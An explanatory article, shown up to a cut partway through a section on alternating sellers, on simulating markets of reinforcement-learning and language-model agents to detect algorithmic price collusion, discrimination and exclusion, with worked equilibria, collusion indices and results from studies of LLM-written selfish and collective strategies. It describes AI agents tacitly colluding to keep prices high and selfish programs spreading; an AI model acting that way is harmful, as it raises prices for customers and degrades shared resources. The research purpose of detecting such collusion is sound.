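# Simulating populations of AI agents to find collusion, discrimination and exclusion

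## What makes an equilibrium dangerous

An agent in a simulated market is a program that makes its own decisions, such as what price to set, which partner to trade with or how much to bid in an auction, and observes the result of each decision before making the next. When several agents share a market for hundreds or millions of rounds, their behaviour often settles into a stable pattern, called an equilibrium. Many equilibria are harmless, but others keep prices high for customers, shut out a competitor or leave one group of participants worse off than another. This can happen even though nobody programmed the agents to do it. An equilibrium is dangerous if it causes such harm and the agents have no reason, or no learned tendency, to leave it.

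Most of the simulations use reinforcement learners or prompted language-model agents. A reinforcement learner starts with no knowledge of its market. It tries prices, tracks the profit each one brings, and comes to prefer those that have paid well, though it sometimes tries another at random. Q-learning, the variety that economists have studied most, stores its estimates in a table with one entry for every combination of situation and price. A prompted language-model agent is a model of the kind behind chatbots, already trained on a large body of text. It receives an instruction, such as to earn as much profit as possible, and a record of past rounds, and it writes back a price. The model itself does not change between rounds. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, stress that such an agent's objective is whatever its prompt describes,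 with no formal payoff function behind it. This makes the agent harder to inspect, because a researcher can read a Q-learner's whole plan from its table but has to show a language model a particular history to find out how it would respond.

### Two sellers, one round

In economics, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff for each player that depends on what all of them do. A strategy is a plan that covers every situation the player might face. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

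A small market makes this concrete. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use one with two sellers, each offering a product of quality 2 that costs 1 to make. Customers choose according to logit demand, a standard formula under which a better or cheaper product attracts more buyers, but never all of them. Seller 1's share of the customers is

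e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1 ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The number μ, here 0.25, measures how different the products are in customers' eyes; the smaller it is, the more readily they switch. The 1 at the end stands for the outside option, which is to buy nothing. A seller's profit, per potential customer, is its share times the difference between its price and its cost. The formula is worth learning because it recurs across the field: *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), for example, applies it to Q-learners and language models alike.

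A seller that raises its price slightly earns more on each customer who stays but loses the customers who leave. The two effects cancel when price minus cost equals μ/(1 − share), and if both sellers satisfy that condition at once, neither can gain by changing its price. This happens at a price of about 1.473, where each seller has 47% of the customers and a profit of 0.223. This is the competitive price, meaning the Nash equilibrium price of a single round. It is well above the cost of 1 even though nobody is restraining competition, because, as *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes, differentiated products give each seller some market power. A price above cost is therefore not by itself evidence of collusion.

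The monopoly price is the one that maximises the sellers' joint profit. Here it is about 1.925, and each seller earns a profit of 0.337. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out that the outside option keeps the monopoly price finite in this type of market. If customers could not walk away, two sellers acting together could raise prices without limit. Any price above the competitive one is supracompetitive, whatever its cause.

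Both sellers earn more when they both charge 1.925 than when they both charge 1.473. But they cannot sustain 1.925 in a single round, because if one charges it, the other earns the most by undercutting to about 1.662.

| Situation | Seller A: price, profit | Seller B: price, profit | Customers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both competitive | 1.473, 0.223 | 1.473, 0.223 | 6% |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925, 0.337 | 1.925, 0.337 | 27% |
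| A undercuts B | 1.662, 0.412 | 1.925, 0.201 | 16% |

If B then plays its best reply to 1.662, it charges about 1.555. A's best reply to that is 1.508, and the steps shrink until both charge 1.473.

The last column shows part of the harm. At the monopoly price, customers pay more and about a fifth of them stop buying. The usual measure of customers' gain from trade under logit demand (μ times the logarithm of the formula's denominator) falls from 0.715 to 0.327, a loss of 0.388. The two sellers together gain only 0.229, so customers and sellers combined lose 0.159.

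### The same game, again and again

In a repeated game, the same players meet every round and can react to earlier rounds. A seller can therefore follow a strategy such as "charge 1.925 as long as the other seller does". How much the future matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a player multiplies profit that arrives one round later. The next round's profit counts almost as much as this round's at δ = 0.95, but only a fifth as much at δ = 0.2.

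Take the harshest simple plan, which economists call the grim trigger: charge the monopoly price until somebody departs from it, then charge the competitive price for ever. A seller that goes along with the plan earns the monopoly profit in every round, worth

monopoly profit / (1 − δ).

A seller that undercuts earns the undercut profit once and the competitive profit ever after, worth

undercut profit + δ × competitive profit / (1 − δ).

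Going along is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (undercut profit − monopoly profit) / (undercut profit − competitive profit).

The numerator is what a seller gains by undercutting for one round, and the denominator is how far its profit then falls. With four decimals, the example gives (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) = 0.0742 / 0.1888, or about 0.39. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports a threshold of about 40% for the same market. At δ = 0.95, well above the threshold, colluding is worth 6.75 and undercutting 4.65, but at δ = 0.2 undercutting is worth more, 0.47 against 0.42.

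The threat in this plan is credible because competitive pricing is itself a Nash equilibrium, so a seller gains nothing by departing from the punishment once it has begun. But the argument fails if both sellers know which round is last. Both will compete in that round, since neither can be punished afterward. Because they will compete in the last round whatever happens, the threat of punishment can't deter either from undercutting in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

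It also requires sellers to see each other's prices quickly. If a seller can undercut for k rounds before its rival notices, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.39, so δ must be at least about 0.63 for two rounds and 0.83 for five. This fits research on human cartels. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) draws on that research to list the conditions that make collusion easier: few participants who meet repeatedly and can observe one another, large shared gains, high barriers to newcomers, and a believable punishment for cheats. Pricing software that reads rivals' prices continuously lets sellers observe one another with almost no effort.

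### Many equilibria, and no theory of which one

When sellers are patient, the game has many equilibria. Sellers can charge the monopoly price backed by the grim trigger, charge 1.473 in every round regardless of history, or charge a common price of 1.70 backed by the same threat, for which a δ of about 0.17 is enough. Game theory's folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

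Repeated-game theory identifies the outcomes that could last, but it can't be used to predict which of them a given pair of programs will reach. Bichler and colleagues call it "an existence theory, not a selection theory". Which outcome the programs reach depends on the learning process: how the agents start out, how much they experiment, and which experiments happen to coincide.

It is hard to work out on paper how a group of learning agents will end up behaving. Each agent's best action depends on the others, which are also changing, so the usual guarantees for a single learner in a fixed environment no longer hold. Calvano and colleagues point out that several Q-learners are not guaranteed to settle down at all, let alone at a Nash equilibrium, so they ran the agents and checked afterwards. This difficulty remains the main reason to simulate, although theorists have since proved some results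 for restricted cases.

The problem extends beyond prices. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that when many adaptive AI systems and people interact, settling into a bad equilibrium is a greater worry than failing to reach one. Small details, such as when a system is deployed or how its interface is designed, might determine which equilibrium they reach, and leaving a bad one could be difficult or impossible. This is a position paper that draws on older models of tipping points, so its claim about deployed AI is a plausible extrapolation, not a measurement. In the narrower case of language-model sellers, Bichler and colleagues did find that the interface affects where prices settle.

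### Stable, but not an equilibrium

A pattern can also last because no agent tries anything else. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that this can happen to Q-learners. Their firms start with a table of zeros, experiment for a limited time, and then always pick the price with the highest entry. Suppose every firm happens to charge the same high price during the experiments. The entry for that price rises above zero, while the entry for undercutting stays at zero because no firm has tried it. When the experiments end, the firms keep charging the high price, so they never try undercutting and never correct the mistaken zero.

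The firms in this market do not punish each other. Chica and colleagues call the simplest version of such collusion "naive collusion", in which each firm charges the high price whatever the others did in the previous round. This is not a Nash equilibrium unless the high price is already the equilibrium of a single round. In the two-seller example, a firm facing a naive rival at 1.925 could charge 1.662 in every round and earn 0.412 per round instead of 0.337, about 22% more. The firm misses this profit because it has never checked whether another price would earn more.

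The proof shows that such a lock-in has a positive probability, not that it is likely. It also applies to the competitive price if sellers earn a profit there, so the same firms with the same blank tables can end up at either price, depending on the luck of their experiments. Other work points to the same weakness in different learners. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) finds that algorithms that experiment rarely keep errors in their estimates for long periods and can settle on dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the rival does. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) explains that algorithms with no memory of past prices can stay at high prices even though they cannot punish anyone. Economists call such outcomes spurious collusion, and call collusion genuine only when reward and punishment sustain the high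 prices.

A customer pays 1.925 whether the high price comes from the threat of retaliation or from software that fails to optimise. Calvano and colleagues think the difference still matters a good deal, because firms would soon discard software that grossly fails to optimise, so spurious high prices should be short-lived outside the laboratory. That seems right where the lost profit is large and easy to notice, but less convincing where a firm sees healthy margins and has no reason to look further. Spurious high prices are, however, more fragile. A single competitor can break a naive pattern by trying a lower price and keeping the extra profit, but where rivals retaliate, it learns that undercutting is unprofitable and returns to the higher price.

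### Collusion, discrimination and exclusion

Harmful stable patterns come in three broad kinds, which differ mainly in who bears the cost.

Collusion is a pattern in which competitors benefit from limiting competition among themselves, at the expense of outsiders, especially customers. They may keep prices high, or divide a market so that each leaves the other's customers alone. Collusion is explicit if the participants agree on these limits in messages, and tacit if they reach them without communicating.

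Writers disagree about what counts as collusion. Idowu and colleagues define it broadly as a coordinated departure from rules or norms that benefits the participants at others' expense. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington in requiring a scheme of reward and punishment that gives firms an incentive to keep prices up, which excludes the naive firms described above. Courts in the United States require an agreement, so they generally treat tacit coordination as lawful. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term because of its legal implications. The economists' narrower definition is more useful for simulations because researchers can test for it. High prices whose cause is still unknown can then be called "supracompetitive".

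Agents can coordinate without colluding. Two delivery services that divide a city to avoid sending half-empty vans down the same street may save everyone money. If they divide it so that neither has to compete on price, they are colluding, even though their routes look identical. Idowu and colleagues list the difficulty of telling these cases apart among the open problems in automatically detecting collusion between AI agents.

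Discrimination is a pattern in which agents treat others worse because of a visible trait that marks them as members of a group. It harms the members of that group, whether people or programs, including those who would have been excellent partners. It may also harm the agents doing the choosing, since they pass over good partners, so discrimination can persist without benefiting anybody. It can persist in the same way as the naive high price, because an agent that stops choosing partners from a group after two bad experiences collects no further evidence about that group. It can also be a true Nash equilibrium. If members of a group expect rejection whatever they do, they have no reason to make the effort to become better partners, and rejecting them is then the best reply.

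Exclusion is a pattern in which the conduct of others denies some participants trade, partners or resources. A seller whose product is worse and more expensive than its rivals' will lose customers even in a healthy market, and that is not exclusion. A seller is excluded if it could serve those customers well but every supplier deals only with its established rivals. This harms the seller first, and in a market it usually harms customers too, because the excluded seller was the one most likely to undercut the rest.

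## How a simulation is built and how its equilibria are found

To look for any of these patterns, a researcher must decide what game the agents play, what kind of agents play it, whom they meet, what they can see, how long they play and what result would count as normal. Each choice can change the outcome, so two studies may seem to disagree about AI agents only because the researchers made different choices.

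### The game

Most pricing studies use the price-setting game described above. In a quantity-setting game, sellers choose how much to produce and the market price falls as total output rises, so colluding means producing less. Bidders in an auction collude by bidding low or by taking turns to win. In trading games, both buyers and sellers make offers. In a shared-resource game, agents draw on a resource such as a fish stock, which recovers only if they leave enough of it. Partner-choice games let agents decide whom to deal with, and researchers need that choice to observe discrimination or exclusion. An open marketplace combines several of these games, with agents searching, negotiating and paying, often in free text.

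The rules of exchange affect the outcome even when the agents, values and costs stay the same. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested the same language-model agents under five sets of trading rules. Four buyers valued a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible total gain was 120, from three trades, and the competitive price was between 65 and 70. In a call market, where everyone submits a sealed offer and a fixed rule matches the best ones, the agents achieved 88.6% of that gain. When random pairs bargained with one proposal each, they achieved 56.4%.

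The rules also affected how buyers and sellers split the gains. Buyers took 83.7% when sellers posted the prices but only 14.3% when buyers posted them, because whoever posted tended to make generous offers. Prices in the second market ended up well above the competitive range, so anyone looking only at the prices might have suspected a cartel, although the sellers had only accepted buyers' offers.

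### The agents

In a tabular Q-learner, q(s, a) is the table entry for a situation s, usually the prices of the last round, and an action a, the learner's own next price. The entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging a now and choosing the best-looking price in every later round. After each round the learner corrects one entry. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, give the rule, which reads as follows with δ for the discount factor:

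new q(s, a) = q(s, a) + α [ r + δ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

Here r is the profit the learner has just earned, s′ is the situation it now faces, and max q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for that situation across all the prices a′ it could charge next. The sum r + δ max q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the value of charging price a. The brackets contain the difference between this estimate and the old entry, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the learner corrects.

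Suppose both sellers charged 1.925 in the last round, and seller A's entry for undercutting to 1.662 is 6.00. A undercuts and earns 0.412. In the new situation, A's highest entry is only 4.50, because B has tended to cut its price after such rounds. With δ = 0.95, the new estimate is 0.412 + 0.95 × 4.50 = 4.687. If α = 0.1, A's entry falls by a tenth of the difference, to about 5.87. The formula has no term for retaliation, so A learns about it only because B's response to being undercut lowers the value of A's next situation.

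The learner also has to try prices that look bad. Grondin and colleagues let it choose at random with probability e^(−βt) in round t. With β = 0.00001, it does so 37% of the time after 100,000 rounds and about once in 22,000 rounds after a million. Reducing this probability slowly gives better estimates, but the learner loses profit on every bad price it tries. They tested this trade-off in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Over a million rounds, agents that stopped experimenting early and never settled on a single outcome still collected about 17% more reward than agents that learned to cooperate fully but slowly.

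Tables grow quickly. Two sellers with 15 possible prices each create 225 situations and 3,375 entries, and remembering one more round raises the number of entries to 759,375. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the situation as input and returns an estimate for each price. The network can apply what it learned at a price of 1.70 to a price of 1.71, while a table keeps separate entries for them. However, a researcher can no longer read the whole plan off a list.

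A prompted language model can set a sensible first price without experimenting. Some researchers train the model further on the results of its own play. Others have it write a program once and let the program play. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes this last approach. One program that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote as an "altruistic" strategy contributes to a common fund in the first round and keeps contributing as long as at least half of the others did in the previous round. If fewer did, it contributes with a probability that falls in steps to 25%. A "selfish" program by GPT-5.4 Mini starts by keeping its money, and stops contributing for good once fewer than half of the others have contributed in two rounds in a row.

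A developer can read such code before releasing it. Generating the code also takes one request to the model instead of one in every round, which makes populations of hundreds practical. But the program can't change its approach when the game reaches a situation that its conditions don't cover.

### Who plays, what they see and for how long

The easiest population to build consists of copies of one algorithm or model, which is called self-play. It can exaggerate the risk of collusion, because the copies share their learning settings as well as their method. Grondin and colleagues point out that earlier studies varied these settings between experiments but gave all the agents within each experiment the same ones. When they let the settings differ between agents, the agents found it hard to reach an outcome in which all of them earned more than the competitive profit. Real competitors would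 have matching settings only if they agreed on them, bought the same product or happened to make the same choices.

Pricing agents usually see every price from the last round. Willis and colleagues instead tell each agent only how many others cooperated, not which ones, so it can't single anybody out. Agents that can also send messages can collude explicitly. For language models, a researcher must also choose the deployment interface, which determines what the model sees, how it must answer and how often it must decide.

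Simulations differ most from actual markets in how long they run. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* notes that the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues needed about 1.5 million rounds to settle. That would take roughly 43 years at one price change every 15 minutes, the interval the paper takes from Amazon's repricing tool. The paper therefore trains its agents beforehand and scores them after 3,000 or 10,000 rounds, which is about one or three months at that rate. Its language-model agents play only 50 rounds, with four possible prices, because every decision costs money.

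Researchers also choose whether to tell the agents which round is last. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* keeps this secret. Willis and colleagues announce 20 rounds, and the selfish programs almost always defect in the final one, as reasoning backward from the last round predicts.

### Repeated runs and a benchmark

A single run is weak evidence, since Q-learners that start with identical blank tables can end up at high or low prices by chance. Researchers therefore repeat the simulation with different seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* uses 500 seeds to train its Q-learners. The spread of the results matters as well as the average, because an average price halfway between competition and monopoly could mean that every run ended there, or that half ended at the competitive price and half at the monopoly price. Simulations with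 language models can also become impossible to repeat, because companies withdraw the models. The same paper could not rerun an earlier pricing experiment on the original models, and the newer ones it used behaved differently.

To compare markets with different costs and customers, researchers convert the outcome to a scale called the collusion index. It comes in two versions:

price index = (mean price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

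profit index = (mean profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the two-seller market, a mean price of 1.775 gives a price index of (1.775 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) = 0.302 / 0.452, or about 0.67. If both sellers charge exactly that price, each earns 0.322, and the profit index is about 0.87. The indices differ because profit hardly changes as the price approaches the monopoly level, so sellers can collect most of the monopoly gain at a lower price. A profit index of 0.87 therefore does not necessarily indicate worse collusion than a price index of 0.67.

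Averages can also hide which seller benefits. If one seller charges 1.662 and the other 1.925, the price index is 0.71 and the profit index is 0.73, but the seller charging 1.925 earns only 0.201, less than it would under ordinary competition.

The list of allowed prices also affects how a price index should be interpreted. The Q-learners in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from one step below the competitive price up to the monopoly price. Sellers who picked among these at random would average a price index of 6/13, or 0.46, without having learned anything. With four prices spaced by the same rule, they would average 0.25. An index should therefore be compared with the average from random play as well as with zero.

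### Letting the agents learn

The most direct way to find an equilibrium is to let the agents play until their behaviour stops changing. This shows which of the many possible outcomes a given learning process reaches.

As the naive firms showed, the result need not be a Nash equilibrium. To check, the researcher can freeze one agent's strategy and compute the most profitable reply to it. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* does this with value iteration, which recalculates the value of every situation until the values stop changing. For language models, it first has to estimate the strategy by presenting each pair of previous prices 16 times and recording how often the model gives each answer. With four prices and two sellers, that takes 256 requests, and the estimate doesn't capture how the model's choices might depend on earlier rounds. Researchers can also force an agent to deviate, or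 pair it with an unfamiliar agent, and observe what happens.

### Filling in a payoff table

A firm that uses software to set its prices chooses the software rather than each price. Empirical game-theoretic analysis models that choice as a game. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of work on the method. The researcher selects a manageable set of strategies, simulates every combination of them many times, and enters the average payoffs in a table. The table defines a small game that standard methods can solve.

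*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* gives a real example, in which two of the options are an untrained Q-learner, which starts with random entries, and a pretrained one, which learned to collude with a training partner. A well-chosen opponent can exploit the pretrained one. Both Q-learners keep learning during 10,000 rounds, with α = 0.5. Each cell gives A's average profit per round, then B's.

| | B untrained | B pretrained |
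|---|---|---|
| A untrained | 0.29, 0.29 | 0.27, 0.31 |
| A pretrained | 0.31, 0.27 | 0.28, 0.28 |

Against an untrained rival, A earns 0.31 with the pretrained program and 0.29 without it. Against a pretrained rival, it earns 0.28 with the program and 0.27 without it. A should therefore choose the pretrained program whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so the bottom-right cell is the Nash equilibrium. Both firms would have earned slightly more in the top-left cell. The equilibrium has a profit index of about 0.5. In the paper's plot of the index over time, the same pairing is at about 0.7, presumably because the table's average includes the early rounds, when the programs were still adapting to each other.

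NashConv is a common measure of how far a cell is from equilibrium. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on learning in games, defines it as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best alternative while the others don't change. In the top-left cell, each firm could gain 0.02, so NashConv is 0.04. In the top-right cell, A could gain 0.01 and B nothing, so it is 0.01. In the bottom-right cell, it is zero. These figures are approximate because the table rounds to two decimals.

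Zero means only that no firm can do better with another program *in the table*. With all ten of the paper's Q-learning options included, the pretrained program was still an equilibrium. But when a further table added versions that start with lower estimates of what cooperation will earn, the equilibrium moved to more robust programs with those lower estimates, and the index fell. A firm that used the old program against the new equilibrium would have lost about 0.010 per round, or 9% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) constructs a more extreme case, in which players can gain more in the full game by deviating from the small table's equilibrium than from any other cell.

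One response is to keep adding the strategies most likely to upset the current solution. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) describes a cycle of solving the table, training a new agent to earn as much as possible against the solution, adding that agent as a new row and column, and solving again. According to the paper, the training takes a lot of data and may fail to find a good reply. If the new agent earns little more than the current strategies do, the outcome may therefore be stable, or the search for a better strategy may have been poor.

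Checking a suspected equilibrium takes much less computation than searching for one, because it requires only the cells that a single player could reach by switching. Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with three bidders in a series of auctions who each bid 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item is worth to them. The only equilibrium is for everyone to bid 30%, for a payoff of 51.5 each. When they added a fourth option of 40%, a bidder who switched to it alone earned about 50.5, so everyone bidding 30% remained an equilibrium. Bids that low can look like the work of a bidding ring, even though each bidder is only making its best reply to the others.

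The rows can also represent choices made by the people who configure the software. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) uses the learning parameters as the strategies and argues that if high prices depend on designers choosing settings that are not best replies to each other, their choice of settings may itself be the collusion.

Tables become unmanageable as groups grow. With interchangeable players, a table for three players and three strategies has only 10 distinct combinations, but one for 64 players and six strategies has more than 11 million. Noise also limits tables. The language-model table in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* has margins of error of 0.006 to 0.009 on its estimated losses, about as large as many of the losses the paper measured among Q-learners.

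### Copying whoever earns more

The third method follows a whole population and lets successful strategies spread. In its best-known form, replicator dynamics, a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) notes that researchers often use it just to search a payoff table for an equilibrium.

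If 90% of firms in the table above use the untrained program, an untrained program earns 0.9 × 0.29 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.288 on average, and a pretrained one earns 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.307. The pretrained program therefore spreads as firms copy it, and it keeps its advantage until every firm uses it. Copying leads to the same outcome as the Nash calculation here, but it can lead to a different one in larger groups.

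Willis and colleagues applied this approach to programs written by language models. They used three games, each with 20 rounds and two actions, cooperate or defect:

- **Public goods.** Each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone, including those who gave nothing.
- **Collective risk.** If at least half the players contribute their unit, everyone receives 2. Otherwise contributors get nothing back. Those who keep their unit have it either way.
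- **Common pool resource.** Players harvest from a shared stock, and defectors take twice as much as cooperators. If everyone holds back, the stock recovers fully. If everyone defects in a single round, it disappears for good.

For each game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "collective" strategies, meant to favour the group, and 512 "selfish" ones, making 9,216 programs across all the games. Each model first described a strategy in words and then translated it into code. These are small models, and the researchers kept reasoning effort low to save money.

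The researchers first ran each model's programs against one another, in groups of 4 to 256 with different proportions of collective and selfish strategies. They scored welfare from 0%, the worst total payoff the game allows, to 100%, the best. In the public goods game, Gemini's programs did well even when all of them were selfish. Welfare among Claude's and GPT's programs dropped sharply once the share of collective programs fell to around 40%, and groups with a majority of selfish GPT programs came close to the worst possible result. No model was safest in every setting. In the common pool game, Gemini's programs did well in every group of four, but even an all-collective group of 64 reached only about 50%.

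Next, the researchers let the users of these programs imitate one another. Each of 512 simulated users had one of six combinations of model and attitude. In every generation, each user played four games in random groups, then compared its payoff with that of one randomly chosen peer and copied the peer's combination with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × payoff gap)),

where the payoff gap is the peer's payoff minus the user's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. With β = 1, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time and the most successful possible peer 73% of the time at most, so the pressure in any one generation is mild. Occasional random changes kept all six combinations available. The table averages the last 100 of 2,000 generations over 100 runs.

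| Game | Groups of 4: collective users, welfare | Groups of 64: collective users, welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40%, 65% | 11%, 4% |
| Collective risk | 18%, 57% | 9%, 23% |
| Common pool resource | 56%, 91% | 19%, 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games and welfare collapsed. Selfish GPT programs alone made up 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. Welfare in the public goods game was 4%, meaning that agents made only 4% of the possible contributions. The collective risk game's score of 23% is no better, because a group of 64 scores about 24% when nobody contributes.

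Willis and colleagues attribute the large effect of group size to a form of group selection. If half the users are collective, about one in 16 randomly formed groups of four is entirely collective. Such groups do very well, and other users copy their members. A group of 64 is practically never entirely collective, so selfish users almost always have somebody to exploit. Larger groups also strengthen the incentive to defect. The game doubles contributions whatever the group size, so a player gets back 0.50 of each unit it gives in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The effect of group size would therefore probably be smaller in a game where the benefit to each contributor did not fall as the group grew.

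In the collective risk game, imitation can lead to a worse outcome than self-interest alone would. In a single round with 64 players, it is a Nash equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because one contributor can't reach the threshold of 32. A better Nash equilibrium has exactly 32 contributors, since any of them who stopped would keep one unit but lose two. However, while the threshold is met, users who don't contribute earn one unit more than those who do, so others copy them until too few contributors remain. If the 32 contributors considered how stopping would affect their own earnings instead of copying whoever earned more, they would keep contributing.

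The result for large groups held when the researchers changed their assumptions. Having each user play 16 games per generation instead of four made almost no difference. In groups of 64, welfare ranged from 19% to 26% with weaker selection (β = 0.25) and from 1% to 24% with stronger selection (β = 4). Selfish users don't always bring poor results. In the common pool game with groups of four, only 12% of users were collective under stronger selection, yet welfare rose to 94%. This was because 87% of users had adopted selfish Gemini programs, which happen to manage a small shared stock well.

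The population's resting point isn't necessarily a Nash equilibrium, because users could choose only among six combinations and the researchers did not search for a program that would do better. The model also leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, both of which would slow the spread of selfish strategies. Its agents are anonymous and can't talk, build reputations or exclude a free-rider. Willis and colleagues treat the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast. The risk seems most relevant to services such as a rate-limited online interface, where thousands of assistants draw on the same capacity without identifying one another.

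## Price collusion among reinforcement-learning agents

In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak let Q-learners choose how much to produce and found that they held output below the competitive level, which raised prices. But Calvano and colleagues point out that output fell even further when the learners had no memory and gave no weight to future rounds. Such learners can't punish a rival or be deterred by punishment, so the result looked more like bad learning than collusion. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined the learners' strategies as well as their prices, and much of the later work started from their 2020 design.

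### The founding study

The market is the two-seller one described earlier, with a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. Each seller picks from 15 evenly spaced prices between about 1.43 and 1.97, a range that extends slightly below the competitive price and slightly above the monopoly price. The sellers choose simultaneously, remember only the two prices from the previous round, and use a discount factor of 0.95. At the start, each table entry holds the total discounted profit the seller would earn from a price if its rival chose at random forever.

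Calvano and colleagues tested every combination of 100 values of the learning rate α, from 0.025 to 0.25, and 100 values of the experimentation setting β, up to 0.00002. They ran 1,000 sessions per combination, about ten million in all. A session ended once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 possible situations for 100,000 rounds in a row, or after a billion rounds. Nearly all sessions settled, after about 400,000 rounds when the sellers experimented little and several million when they experimented a lot.

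The average profit index lay between 0.70 and 0.90 across all settings. Most of the detailed results come from one combination, α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004, where the index averaged 0.85. Even with these settings, identical programs reached different pricing patterns. The sellers charged the same constant price in 28% of sessions and different constant prices in 37%. In 24% they alternated between two pairs of prices, and in the remaining 12% they followed longer cycles, which brought the lowest profits.

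About half the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium. In the others, sellers usually earned only slightly less than the best attainable payoff. The average loss across all sessions was 0.2% of that payoff.

The high prices are easy to reproduce. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market and found a mean price index of 0.67. They disagree with the original study about whether the threat of punishment sustains those prices.

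Calvano and colleagues also tested conditions where collusion could not be profitable. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, just under the threshold for the grim trigger, the profit index fell to 0.16. Part of what remained comes from the list of allowed prices, since sellers who settle on the first price above the competitive one already score 0.12. Sellers without memory made similarly modest gains. Contrary to the theory, the index rose slightly as the discount factor fell further. Calvano and colleagues suspect a side effect, because the discount factor also changes how quickly new information displaces old.

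### More sellers, unequal costs and uncertain demand

Calvano and colleagues then changed the market in various ways, one at a time.

| Market | Average profit index |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0.76 |
| One seller's cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Demand varies at random, smaller swings | 0.80 |
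| Demand varies at random, larger swings | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| Products are perfect substitutes | above 0.77 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |

The drop with three and four sellers is partly due to poorer learning. Each seller's table grows from 3,375 entries with two sellers to more than 750,000 with four, while the amount of experimenting stays the same. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers experiment more, the index recovered to about 0.75. People also seem to find it harder to collude in larger groups. In early laboratory experiments, tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost absent with four, although some later experiments found more of it.

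Economists usually expect unequal costs to hinder collusion, because the sellers must agree on how to divide the profit as well as on prices. The Q-learners coordinated anyway, but on a division that favoured the less efficient seller. That division alone lowers the index, because joint profit would have been higher if the lower-cost seller had served more of the market.

Entry and exit reduced collusion the most. The outsider arrived or left with a probability of 0.1% or 0.01% per round, so it typically stayed for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds. The sellers reached a Nash equilibrium in fewer than 10% of these sessions. Each test changed only one feature, so the table doesn't show how much collusion would remain in a market with four unequal sellers, uncertain demand and regular newcomers, which is closer to what a real seller faces.

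### Sellers who take turns

Competing firms rarely change their prices at the same instant, so Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, let two Q-learners move alternately, each holding its price while the other responded. Their products were identical and cost nothing to make. Buyers bought only at the lower price, and total sales equaled one minus that price. Joint profit was highest when both sellers charged 0.5, which earned each of them 0.125 per round. Each seller chose among seven prices and saw only its rival's current price, so its Q-table had 49 entries.

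The competitive benchmark is less obvious when patient sellers take turns setting prices. Pricing near cost forever is not the natural outcome, because a seller can raise its price and expect the other to follow. Klein used the most competitive pattern that theory supports for such sellers, a cycle in which they undercut each other step by step until one returns to a high price. Each earns about 0.061 per round on average.

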